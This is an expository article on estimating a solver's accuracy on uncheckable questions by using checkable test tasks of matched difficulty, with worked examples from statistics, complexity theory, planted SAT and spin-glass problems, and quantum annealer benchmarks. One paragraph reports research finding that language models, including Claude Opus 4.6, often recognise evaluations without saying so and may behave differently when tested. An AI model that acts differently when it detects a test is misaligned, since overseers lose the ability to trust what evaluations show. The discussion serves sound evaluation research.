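# Constructing verifiable tasks matched in difficulty to unverifiable ones

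## What it takes for a checkable task to stand in for an uncheckable one

Constructing verifiable tasks matched in difficulty to unverifiable ones is a way to estimate how reliably a person, computer program or AI system answers questions that nobody can check at the time. The builder writes questions with known answers, tries to make them as hard as the questions of interest and similar in kind, and uses the share answered correctly as the estimate. Physicists have used versions of the method on quantum computers, risk analysts on panels of experts, and AI researchers on language models.

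Suppose a chemist asks an AI system whether a compound that no one has yet made will bind to a certain protein, and the system answers yes. Nobody in the laboratory can tell from the answer whether it is right, and making the compound and running the assay would take months. The laboratory does know that the same system got 81.5% of a set of binding questions right, all of them about compounds that chemists had already measured. Whether it should place 81.5% confidence in the new answer depends on how the measured compounds relate to the unmade one.

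The solver is whoever or whatever answers the questions. The question about the unmade compound is a target task, meaning one whose answer we want but cannot check now. Each question about a measured compound is a test task, which we can check and use as a stand-in for the target tasks. Test tasks match target tasks if the solver is right equally often on both, after adjusting for differences in their mix. A task's difficulty is how likely a given solver is to fail it, so the same task can be harder for a chemist than for a program, or the reverse.

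People easily confuse a task's difficulty for the solver, its difficulty for a human, and the difficulty of checking its answer. Multiplying a pair of thousand-digit numbers by hand would take weeks, but a laptop does it in an instant. No known program on an ordinary computer can recover two sufficiently large primes from their product, yet anyone with a laptop can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Some easy questions have answers that nobody can check. It almost certainly did not rain at a given spot in the middle of the Sahara on a given day in the year 900, but no record exists to confirm it. Mathematics with formal proofs is easy to check. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calls it an exceptional case, because a sound proof checker measures exactly what the mathematician wants, a valid proof.

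A solver can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the subject of the task. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives examples from the building of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Some task writers began with a task that models could solve and deleted words from the instructions until the models failed. Models failed other tasks only because their answer had a dollar sign where the checker expected a plain number. Fixing a bug sometimes turned a very hard task into a very easy one. A test full of such tasks could have the same failure rate as the target tasks and still be a poor stand-in, because the failures would come from quirks of wording that the targets do not share, and the next version of the solver might pass them all at once.

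### From a test score to an estimate

Sort the tasks into kinds, and let x stand for a kind. Then

target accuracy = Σₓ a(x) · q(x)

where a(x) is the solver's accuracy on target tasks of kind x and q(x) is the share of that kind among the targets. The q(x) come from looking at the targets, which does not require knowing their answers. Test results can supply the a(x) under two conditions. Among tasks of the same kind, being checkable must make no difference to whether the solver is right; call this the sameness condition. And every kind found among the targets must occur in the test; call this the coverage condition.

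The chemist's 81.5% might come from a test like the one in this table, set against two possible collections of targets.

| Kind of task | Solver's accuracy | Share of the test | Share of targets, case A | Share of targets, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Absent from the test | unknown | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 81.5% | 59% | 44% to 74% |

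In case A the solver is exactly as good on each kind of target as it was on the test, but it gets only 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59% of the targets right. It scored 81.5% on the test because most of the test questions were easy. In case B the easy and hard targets together contribute 19 + 25 = 44 points, and the remaining 30% of targets could all be wrong or all be right, so the solver's accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 74%. The width of that range is the share of targets that the test does not cover. If the chemist has grounds for thinking that the missing kind is no easier than the hard kind, the upper end drops from 74% to 59%.

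Work on language models uses the same arithmetic. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy separately for each level of difficulty or subject, then weights each test item by its kind's share of actual use divided by that kind's share of the benchmark. In case A, an easy item gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, and a hard one 0.8/0.3, about 2.67. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. On a test of 100 questions, the 30 hard ones would carry four-fifths of the weight, and the estimate of 59% would have a standard error of about 7 points. If the benchmark has no items of some kind, reweighting can't fill the gap, and accuracy can only be bounded. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes such bounds for a classifier's error in a setting with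 no available data, using causal assumptions to tighten the bounds.

An average can also make a worse solver look better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two driving models. Model A predicts human driving on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B, but responds worse to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, model A has the better average score, though it is far more dangerous.

Statisticians need the same two conditions to apply clinical trial results to other patients. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) calls them conditional exchangeability for study selection (patients with the same treatment and the same relevant characteristics have the same outcomes inside and outside the trial) and positivity of selection (every type of patient in the target population had some chance of entering the trial). Cancer trials often enrol few or no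 African American patients, so coverage fails when doctors apply the results to these patients. Degtiar and Rose add that the characteristics used to sort patients cannot include one that completely divides the study from the target, such as the type of hospital when the trial took place in teaching hospitals and the target patients attend community clinics. Checkability is such a characteristic, because every test task has it and no target task does. Test scores alone therefore cannot show whether the sameness condition holds, and this objection is most serious for datasets built to replace questions no one can label.

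Medicine also has a well-studied case in which the checked and unchecked groups differ. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers studying the PSA test's accuracy therefore know the true state only of men the test itself picked out, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Such data overstate the share of sick patients the test catches and understate the share of healthy patients it clears, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, is close to the formula above. It takes the proportion of diseased patients among those with a biopsy and applies it to those without. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several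 tests. The correction is reliable only if the two groups are alike after allowing for their test results, and in the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* it was inadequate when the data contained few missed cancers. An AI system's accuracy on checkable questions probably overstates its accuracy on uncheckable ones, because people can check a question mostly when someone has already settled it and written about it, and a language model learns from that same writing.

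Both conditions depend on what counts as a kind, which the test results do not determine. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before some date was green. Those observations fit the claim that emeralds are green, but they fit equally well with the claim that emeralds are "grue", meaning either examined before the date and green, or not examined by then and blue. The two claims imply the same colour for every emerald examined before the date and different colours for any first examined after it. Likewise, a run of correct answers to legal questions may show skill at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognising patterns from familiar exam books. All three descriptions fit the test items, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for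 a memo on current law with citations. Reynolds's warning about shared nouns follows from this. A benchmark and a firm's work may both include "legal tasks", but the shared label is no evidence that skill on one transfers to the other.

Broad kinds make coverage easy, since almost every target belongs to a kind in the test, but tasks of one broad kind may differ in ways that change the solver's accuracy. Narrow kinds make it more believable that the solver is equally accurate on tasks of the same kind, but they leave many targets with no counterpart in the test, which widens the range, as in case B. I know of no general rule for how narrow the kinds should be. In practice, builders stop dividing them when they have too little data to go further.

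### Five arguments for a match

The test results cannot establish the sameness condition, so builders have to argue for it. They do this in roughly five ways, which they often combine.

The most direct way to match difficulty is to make the test tasks by the same process that produces the targets. *Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. It is not hard to write a generator that produces numbers together with their factors, with every number of a given length equally likely, although no one knows an efficient algorithm for factoring such numbers. A solver's accuracy on the generated numbers is then its accuracy on random numbers of that length, including those whose factors nobody knows. The argument weakens when the builder's process differs from the one that produces the targets. With a planted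 solution, the builder picks the answer first and constructs the problem around it, which may leave traces that make the problem easier. Construction can also make a task harder than intended. Bercovich describes task writers who generate data from a private hypothesis and then write a checker that accepts only that hypothesis, which may leave other people unable to find the accepted answer.

Other builders measure difficulty and pair tests with targets that score alike. Since failures on the targets can't be counted, the measure has to be something one can collect without the answer: the time experts spend, their ratings, disagreement among several solvers, or the solver's own stated confidence. Expert ratings measure difficulty for humans, which may be a poor guide to difficulty for the solver. Admitting only questions that current models fail ties the measure to those models. Zhang and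 colleagues collected automatic signals (judge scores, confidence and disagreement) for every item in eight benchmarks, and treated them as too biased to replace correct labels. Combining the signals with labels on a small sample gave a relative efficiency between 2.73 and 11.03 (roughly, how many times as many labels one would need without them). But they drew that sample at random from the whole pool, so labelled and unlabelled items were alike by design. Checkable questions are not a random sample of all questions, and the signals don't correct for that.

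Another argument is that a solver that cannot tell test tasks from target tasks cannot vary its effort or strategy between them. Its accuracy can still differ, however. Suppose the chemist's system cannot tell measured compounds from unmeasured ones and says "binds" equally often for both. Chemists tend to measure compounds that look promising, so the measured ones may bind more often, and the same habit of answering yes will then earn a higher score on the test.

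Language models can sometimes recognise a test, which casts doubt on the assumption that the solver cannot tell a checkable task from an uncheckable one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six models could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluation settings, against 12.5% for its predecessor, while the rate of raising the matter unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Because recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, an argument from indistinguishability needs evidence that the solver cannot tell the tasks apart, and its failure to mention a test is only weak evidence of that. A change in behaviour caused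 by recognition would also violate an assumption described by Degtiar and Rose, that being in the study does not itself alter the effect under study.

Sometimes a builder can check both simplified and full tasks over part of the range, and then extrapolate. If accuracy on the two agrees wherever both can be checked, the builder assumes that it also agrees where only the simplified tasks can be. Physicists did this with quantum circuits, which they simplified until an ordinary computer could verify the output. The strength of the argument depends on how far it extrapolates and on whether anything new happens over that range. Reynolds asks for replication at new levels of whatever dimension the claim extends over, such as size, site or period. A few agreements spread over a widening range of sizes are better evidence about large sizes than ten agreements at small ones.

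Finally, a builder can record the solver's answers and wait to score them, since some targets become checkable when an experiment finishes or a proof appears. This is the only one of the five arguments that uses the targets themselves, but the scores come too late to help with the decision for which the chemist wanted the answer. They can support trust in later answers, though the solver may have changed in the meantime. The questions that get settled are also a selected group, as the men with biopsies were, because chemists will make and assay the compounds that they or the system considered promising.

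### Random self-reduction, where a match has a proof

In one setting, a builder can prove that the checkable task matches the uncheckable one. The builder rewrites the question they care about as several questions, each a random draw from the test. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Goldwasser and Micali in 1984. Lipton, and then Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, turned it into a way to get right answers from faulty programs.

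Take the function f(x) = ax mod p: multiply x by a fixed number a, divide by a prime p and keep the remainder. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Lecture 12*, of a course on randomness and computation, list it among the linear functions, those for which f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Let P be a program that should compute f but gives wrong answers on a fraction e of all inputs. To find f at a particular x, choose r at random from 0 to p − 1, run P on x + r and on r, and subtract, working mod p throughout:

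P(x + r) − P(r)

If both runs are right, the result is a(x + r) − ar = ax. For example, with p = 101, a = 7 and x = 30, the random choice might be r = 85. Then x + r = 115, which is 14 mod 101. The program should return 7 × 14 = 98 for the input 14, and 7 × 85 = 595, which is 90 mod 101, for the input 85. The difference is 8, which equals 7 × 30 = 210 mod 101.

We choose r at random, and x + r is also random because it takes each of the p values exactly once as r runs through them. Each run therefore has probability e of getting an input on which P fails, and the chance that at least one run does is at most 2e, even though the two inputs depend on each other. This bound holds for every x, including an x on which P itself always fails. So if we measure an error rate of 5% on random inputs, the answer for any chosen x is wrong at most 10% of the time. Repeating with fresh values of r and taking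 the most common answer reduces this further. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong start from a program that is right on at least 7/8 of inputs, so each attempt is right with probability at least 3/4, and show that the number of repetitions needed to push the error below β grows only with log(1/β).

Both conditions from the formula hold here without any judgement about kinds. The target x can be as unusual as one likes, because the solver never receives it. The solver receives two inputs, x + r and r, each with exactly the distribution of the test inputs. A solver that handles one query at a time cannot determine x, so the argument from indistinguishability becomes a theorem. The proof requires the queries to be kept apart, since a solver that receives both can subtract and recover x. Erata and colleagues describe the corresponding arrangement for private data, in which a weak device sends the two queries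 to two powerful devices that do not communicate.

One can even measure the error rate with almost no answer key, by picking random x and y and checking whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). According to Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, if this check fails with a probability δ below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The threshold cannot be raised, because a function given by Coppersmith, which returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the remainder of x on division by 3, fails the check exactly 2/9 of the time and differs from the nearest linear function on two-thirds of inputs. To confirm that the linear function P is close to is f(x) = ax mod p, it is enough to compute the corrected value at x = 1 and compare it with a, since a linear function here is fixed by its value at 1.

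Anyone can check multiplication mod p directly. The permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant's formula with every minus sign replaced by a plus, is a harder case, because complexity theorists expect no efficient algorithm for it. Lipton observed that over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication) the permanent is a polynomial of low degree. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* gives a procedure for a d × d matrix, which is to move away from the matrix in a random direction, ask the solver for the permanent at d + 1 other points along that line, fit a polynomial to the answers, and read off its value at the start. This works because each of those points is a uniformly random matrix, and the permanents along the line form a polynomial in one variable of degree d. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the solver has to get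 21 queries right, so a 1% error rate on random matrices guarantees only that the final answer is wrong at most 21% of the time.

Most questions lack this structure. A random self-reduction needs a set of inputs that can be sampled uniformly, a rule that turns any input into random ones, and a rule that recovers the original answer from the answers to those random inputs. No one knows how to convert the chemist's question about one compound into questions about randomly drawn compounds whose answers combine to answer it. The same is true of legal, historical and medical questions, for which it is not even clear what a uniform draw would be.

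The list of suitable functions in mathematics is growing. Experts derived reductions by hand for four decades, but Erata and colleagues built a program, Bitween, that searches for them automatically. It found reductions for 43 of 80 functions using a fixed set of query rules, and for 64 of 80 when language models proposed further rules. Its results include the first known reduction for the sigmoid function used in neural networks. The functions tested were exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and the like, which satisfy many algebraic identities, so the 80% rate is no guide to questions in general.

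Theory also gives a reason to expect limits. NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, are the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that this infinite sequence of problem classes stops growing at some level, and most complexity theorists believe that it never does. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, reached the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. They showed that, unless the hierarchy collapses, no self-corrector for an NP-complete problem can fix its queries in advance and recover right answers from a program that is usually right on inputs from some distribution that can be sampled. Neither proof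 covers reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers.

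## Spin-glass and satisfiability problems built around a known answer

Self-reductions that fix their queries in advance almost certainly do not exist for NP-complete problems, so people who test solvers on such problems have to argue for a match in difficulty another way. Spin glasses, which are physicists' models of disordered magnets, and 3-SAT, a logic problem from computer science, have long been used for such tests. In both, a builder can plant a solution by choosing it first and constructing the problem around it.

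A spin glass has N spins, each either +1 or −1. Every coupled pair of spins s and s′ adds J·s·s′ to the energy, where J is a number drawn at random for that pair. A negative J lowers the energy when the two spins are equal, and a positive J lowers it when they differ. In a large random problem the couplings conflict, so every arrangement of the spins violates some of them, which physicists call frustration. The target task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy, called the ground state. Computing the energy of a proposed arrangement is fast, but proving that no other arrangement has a lower energy is hard, because 500 spins have about 10¹⁵⁰ arrangements and exact methods quickly become too slow as N grows.

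A 3-SAT formula consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x or not-y or z". Each clause contains three literals (a variable or its negation) and rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables. A solution satisfies every clause, which is easy to check. When a solver finds nothing, that result can't be checked, because the formula may have no solution or the solver may have missed it. Random formulas with more than about 4.27 clauses per variable almost certainly have no solution, and those near this threshold appear to be the hardest. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that this difficulty is why nobody can generate large formulas at the threshold and discard the ones without solutions. Physicists treat 3-SAT and spin glasses together. In *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*,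 Barthel, Hartmann, Leone and colleagues (2002) translate 3-SAT into a spin glass to design generators of hard formulas with known solutions.

### How naive planting leaks the answer

The obvious way to plant a solution in 3-SAT is to pick a random assignment A, draw random clauses, and discard every clause that A violates. A then satisfies the formula, however large it is. But discarding those clauses leaves a clue to A in the ones that remain.

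A clause on any three variables can have eight patterns of negation, and the planted assignment A violates exactly one of them. Among the other seven, three patterns have one literal that agrees with A, three have two, and one has all three, so 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 of the 21 literals agree, or 4/7. A solver can therefore guess each variable by majority vote over the clauses that contain it. Near the threshold, a variable appears in about 13 clauses, and the majority vote gives the planted value about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. With 101 appearances, it does so about 93% of the time. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on Survey Propagation, an algorithm that grew out of statistical physics, and found that it solved random formulas up to 4.25 clauses per variable and naively planted ones up to 5.6.

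Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2004), in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, tried to cancel the pull toward the hidden solution by hiding two, A and its opposite, and keeping only the clauses that both satisfy. The resulting formulas were about as hard as random ones for programs that search by branching and backtracking. WalkSAT, which starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, still solved them quickly, because once a few variables happen to agree with one of the hidden solutions, neighbouring variables start to line up with it too.

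Jia, Moore and Strain returned to a single hidden assignment and changed the odds of the clauses, adapting a weighting that Achlioptas and Peres had used in a proof. They choose a clause in which t literals agree with A with probability proportional to qᵗ, where q is a number below 1. Clauses that A satisfies several times over become rarer. The right q follows from counting. The seven patterns together contribute 3q + 6q² + 3q³ to the agreeing literals and 6q + 3q² to the disagreeing ones. Setting the two equal and dividing by 3q leaves

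q² + q = 1

so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

| Literals agreeing with A | Sign patterns | Share of clauses, naive planting | Share of clauses, q ≈ 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 42.9% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| Average agreement per literal | | 57.1% | 50% |

With this weighting, a majority vote gives no information about A. Jia and colleagues found that zChaff, a backtracking solver, took about as long on the balanced formulas as on random ones, and that Survey Propagation failed on both at a density of 4.25. WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables on the balanced formulas, but only polynomially on the two older kinds of planted formula. They conclude that the balanced formulas are also harder than random ones for WalkSAT. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared how WalkSAT's running time grows with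 size at a density of 5.5, where random formulas almost never have a solution.

With a smaller q, literals disagree with A more often than they agree, so a search that follows the majority moves away from the solution. With q = 0.4 and more than about 5 clauses per variable, WalkSAT failed to solve typical formulas of only 200 variables within 100 million flips. Such "deceptive" formulas are useful for finding a solver's weaknesses, but they are too hard to stand in for random formulas, whereas naively planted ones are too easy. A builder who looked for the hardest planted problems would choose the deceptive ones and miss the intended difficulty.

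### Quiet planting

Planted problems can still differ from random ones after the majority-vote cue is removed. Planting starts from a solution and builds a problem around it, so a problem with 1,000 solutions comes up roughly 100 times as often as one with 10. If nearly all random problems of a given density have about the same number of solutions, this bias hardly matters, and planted problems are statistically like random ones. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) called this "quiet" planting in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

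Their main example is colouring a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The builder gives each vertex a random colour and then adds random edges between vertices of different colours. As the graphs grow large, planted and random graphs are equivalent if the average number of edges per vertex, c, is no higher than a threshold c_c, which lies below c_s, the point at which random graphs stop being colourable. Between c_c and c_s, the planted colouring and those similar to it outnumber all other colourings together, but Krzakala and Zdeborová argue that a solver cannot distinguish planted graphs from random ones unless it happens to find one of these colourings. They ran a local search program on planted and random graphs of 100,000 vertices, with five colours, and saw no difference in how fast it removed colour clashes.

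Finding the planted colouring stops being hard when the graph's average degree c reaches (k − 1)², where k is the number of colours. For five colours, this threshold is 16. Above it, belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each vertex's colour probabilities from those of its neighbours, moves towards the planted colouring without any hint. For three colours, the planted problem is easy at every density.

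Krzakala and Zdeborová say that their 2009 method does not cover 3-SAT. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) extended it by weighting each solution according to how many literals satisfy each clause. One weighting that works is the balanced one of Jia and colleagues, and its condition reduces to the same equation, q² + q = 1, when clauses have three literals. That weighting was meant to remove one cue, but below a certain density it removes all of them, because the planted formulas have the same distribution as random ones.

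Unlike the self-reduction for multiplication, this result is only partly proven. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved the equivalence for graph colouring, but only up to densities below c_c (3.83 edges per vertex for three colours and 7.81 for four). The rest depends on the cavity method, a technique from the physics of glasses, and Krzakala and colleagues describe their results as "presumably-exact conjectures".

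Where quiet planting works, planted problems are as hard as random ones because of how they are generated, so nobody needs to measure difficulty. A solver has the same success rate on large planted problems as on large random ones. However, this is also where a builder needs the guarantee least. Almost every random formula in the quiet range has a solution, so a solver that finds none has almost certainly failed. Whether a random formula has a solution becomes uncertain near the threshold, where the equivalence is no longer available. The guarantee also covers only random targets. Jia and colleagues note that real problems have structure specific to their application, and quiet planting does not reproduce it.

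### Frustrated loops on the D-Wave chip

With spin glasses the doubt exists at every density, because a solver always returns some arrangement and a better one might exist. This became a pressing problem when the company D-Wave began selling quantum annealers, machines that use quantum fluctuations to look for the ground state of a spin glass. The qubits on its early chips sit in a grid of eight-qubit cells, with couplings only within a cell and between neighbouring cells, a layout called the Chimera graph. Early tests used random couplings. *Glassy Chimeras could be blind to quantum speedup* (Katzgraber, Hamze and Andrist, 2014) showed that such problems behave as spin glasses only at a temperature of exactly zero. At any higher temperature their energy landscape is fairly simple, and ordinary programs do well on them.

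In *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, Hen, Job and colleagues (2015) built harder problems with known answers in four steps.

1. Give each qubit a random value, +1 or −1. This arrangement is the planted answer.
2. Start a random walk at a random qubit and follow the chip's couplings until the walk meets its own path. Keep the closed loop and drop the tail. Repeat until there are M loops, each with at least eight couplings.
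3. On each loop, set every coupling to J = −s·s′, using the planted values, so that the planted arrangement satisfies it. Then reverse the sign of one coupling in the loop, chosen at random.
4. Add the loops together. A pair of qubits that lies on several loops gets the sum of their couplings. Scale the result to fit the chip's range of −1 to 1.

The planted arrangement violates exactly one coupling in each loop, and no arrangement can violate none. Going once round a loop, the spin has to return to its starting value, and with one sign reversed this forces the number of violated couplings to be odd. A loop of eight therefore has a lowest possible energy of −7 + 1 = −6, which the planted arrangement reaches. Write E_k(x) for the energy of loop k in arrangement x, and x* for the planted arrangement. Then, for every x,

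E(x) = Σₖ E_k(x) ≥ Σₖ E_k(x*) = E(x*)

so x* is a ground state of the whole problem, though there may be others with the same energy.

The difficulty depends on the number of loops per qubit. Hen and colleagues measured the median time to solution at each density and found that the strongest classical program they tried, the Hamze–de Freitas–Selby algorithm (HFS), took longest at 0.17 loops per qubit, or about 85 loops on a chip with 503 working qubits. The D-Wave Two machine and the other programs showed a similar peak. When there are few loops, they rarely overlap, and each is an easy problem of its own. When there are many, several loops often share a coupling. A loop of eight couplings reverses the sign of only one of them, so the sum over many loops nearly always favours the planted arrangement. A solver can then find the answer by following the couplings from qubit to qubit, much as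 it can by majority vote in naive 3-SAT.

To compare solvers, Hen and colleagues used the time needed to find the ground state at least once with 99% probability. If one run takes time T and succeeds with probability p, this is

T · log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

With T = 20 microseconds and p = 1%, it comes to 458 runs, or about 9 milliseconds. They measured how fast the time grew with problem size, using 100 problems for each setting. At the low densities, which include the hardest problems, D-Wave Two's time grew faster than that of the ordinary programs, which rules out a quantum speedup there. Above about 0.4 loops per qubit, where problems were easier, its time grew more slowly than even HFS's. That could be an artefact, because the machine cannot run for less than 20 microseconds. Small problems need less time than that, so its times on them are too high and the growth looks flatter than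 it is.

These results also show that planted loops match random couplings poorly. At the hardest density, D-Wave Two's median time was about 10 milliseconds, while an earlier study had measured about 100 milliseconds on one class of random problems, so by that measure the planted problems were easier. But the times of two ordinary programs, simulated annealing and simulated quantum annealing, grew considerably faster with size on the planted problems than on the random ones. To match random problems, a builder would have to make the loops harder for the machine but easier for the programs.

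### Patches and tiles

Two later methods tried to stay closer to random problems. Wang, Mandrà and Katzgraber (2017), in *Patch-planting spin-glass solution for benchmarking*, cut a large problem into patches small enough to solve, find a ground state of each, and join the patches with couplings that those ground states already satisfy. The combined arrangement minimizes the energy of every patch and every joining coupling, so it is a ground state of the whole problem. The couplings inside the patches can be random, but the joining couplings are less realistic because all of them are satisfied, whereas some would not be in a random problem.

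To measure difficulty, Wang and colleagues used population annealing, which cools many copies of a system at once, deleting copies with high energy and duplicating those with low energy. If the final population descends from only a few of the original copies, the energy landscape is rugged. They measure this with the entropic family size, which is larger for harder problems. On a three-dimensional lattice, its logarithm grew as the number of patches to the power 0.31 ± 0.03, compared with 0.37 ± 0.04 for random problems of the same sizes. The exponents differ by little more than their combined error, but the distributions show that patched problems are generally easier. Using larger or harder patches narrows the gap.

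The same study tested the match directly. Wang and colleagues planted problems with two, three or four patches on a D-Wave 2X chip with 1,097 working qubits, made 10,000 of each kind, and kept the 1,000 hardest as measured by population annealing. They then ran the machine on these and on 1,000 random problems.

| | Random | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success probability per run | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.115% | 1.27% |
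| Problems the machine never solved | 83.1% | 77.5% | 18.5% | 1.1% |

With four patches, the machine succeeded about 600 times as often on the planted problems as on random ones, even after the selection. With two patches, it succeeded about equally often on both. In the two-patch case, an admission filter, a rule that decides which candidates enter the test, made the planted problems about as hard as the random ones, and a solver other than the one used for filtering confirmed this. The match was shown for one machine at one size, and it required patches that each covered half the chip, which the builder had to solve first.

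Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019), in *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, replaced the patches with tiles of four spins. They colour a square lattice like a chessboard and treat each dark square as a small frustrated problem. The state in which every spin points the same way is a ground state of each small problem, and therefore of the whole lattice. They then disguise this answer as an arbitrary arrangement by reversing a random set of spins and the signs of the affected couplings. The tiles come in four classes, C1 to C4, where a tile of class Cᵢ has i ground states, counting a state and its full reversal as one.

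Perera and colleagues generated 1,000 problems from each class on a 32 × 32 lattice and compared their entropic family sizes with those of 1,000 random problems whose couplings were each +1 or −1. Problems made from C3 or C4 tiles were clearly easier than the random ones, with almost no overlap. Problems made from C2 tiles were at least as hard as the hardest random ones. Mixing the classes gives difficulties in between, so a mixture can match the average difficulty of random problems. Mixtures of C1 and C3 were hardest when about 35% of the tiles were C1, and they were also hardest for simulated annealing and simulated quantum annealing at that proportion.

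Two sets of problems can be equally hard on average for different reasons. In the C2 problems, strong couplings tie about 80% of the spins into a single cluster, and simulations slow down because the system begins to order like an ordinary magnet. Perera and colleagues note that algorithms that flip whole clusters at once could be effective on these problems. Such an algorithm might make the tile problems much easier but barely help with random ones, and a match in difficulty established with older solvers would then no longer hold. Bercovich's command-line tasks that failed on a quirk of wording had the same defect.

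### Difficulty for which solver

Marshall, Martin-Mayor and Hen (2016), in *Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances*, searched directly for harder problems. They started from a random problem on 512 qubits, then repeatedly reversed the sign of one coupling and timed HFS on the result. They kept every change that made HFS slower, and kept those that made it faster only with some probability, so that the search would not get stuck. After 2,500 steps the problems were typically about 30 times as hard as the initial ones, and the hardest problem they found took HFS about 250 times as long as a typical random one.

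For planted problems they exchanged whole loops instead of single couplings, so the answer stayed known. The gain was much smaller. After 2,000 steps the average time had risen by a factor of 4.3, and the hardest planted problem took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the hardest unplanted one. They had not tuned the choice of loops, so the method may do better.

Using 400 of their unplanted problems, Marshall and colleagues also found that problems that are hard for HFS are, on average, hard for other solvers. The time that parallel tempering, a standard simulation method, needed grew roughly as HFS's time to the power 1.4, and D-Wave Two's time grew as HFS's time to the power 2.48. On these trends, a set of problems that takes HFS ten times as long would take parallel tempering about 25 times as long and D-Wave Two about 300 times as long. The easiest group of problems did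 not follow the trends, and there was wide scatter around both. Two sets of problems that are equally hard for HFS could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for another solver if they differ in the features that slow that solver down.

A stronger warning came from problems that D-Wave's own researchers had designed for its 2000Q machine. They tied the eight qubits of each cell together so that they acted as one, and planted frustrated loops on the resulting grid. Common search programs struggled with these problems. In *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017) pointed out that the grid is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing lines, and that an exact algorithm already existed for planar spin glasses. The algorithm converts the problem into pairing up points with the smallest total weight. Its running time grows only polynomially with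 problem size, while the running times of D-Wave's machine and the best general search program they tried grew exponentially. The machine was fast on the small grids that fit on its chip, but at twice the largest number of grid variables the chip could hold, the exact algorithm was about a thousand times faster.

The problems had looked hard because the people who timed them had left out the right algorithm. Mandrà and colleagues anticipate the objection that using this algorithm is cheating because it exploits the problems' planar structure. That objection does not restore the match in difficulty, because the algorithm could not use the same shortcut on a target without that structure. The tile problems of Perera and colleagues are also planar, as they acknowledge, and the same exact algorithm solves them. Mandrà and colleagues recommend non-planar grids, for which no polynomial exact algorithm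 applies. This removes one known shortcut, but measuring running times cannot show that there isn't another.

Planted spin glasses are still used to compare solvers. In *Direct comparison of stochastic driven nonlinear dynamical systems for combinatorial optimization*, Hou, Barzegar and Katzgraber (2025) ran several physics-inspired solvers on random spin glasses with planted answers, including coherent Ising machines (first built as optical devices) and Hopfield neural networks. They used simulated annealing as the baseline and ran every solver on the same software stack, so that differences in programming would not be mistaken for differences in method. Applying their ranking to problems without a planted answer would require knowing that planting helps or hinders all of these solvers equally. In the loop problems on D-Wave Two, planting did not affect the solvers compared equally.

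## Quantum circuits simplified until their output can be checked

The planted tests for D-Wave's machines used problems built around known answers. In 2019 a team at Google instead started with the tasks it was targeting, which were random circuits on the 53 qubits of its quantum computer chip, Sycamore. The team left out parts of these circuits until an ordinary computer could check the results.

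A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, each acting on one or two qubits. Each cycle of Sycamore's circuits had a layer of randomly chosen single-qubit gates and a layer of two-qubit gates between neighbouring qubits. The largest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of 53 zeros and ones. The string usually differs from run to run, because the circuit determines only the probability of each string. The task is to produce strings with those probabilities.

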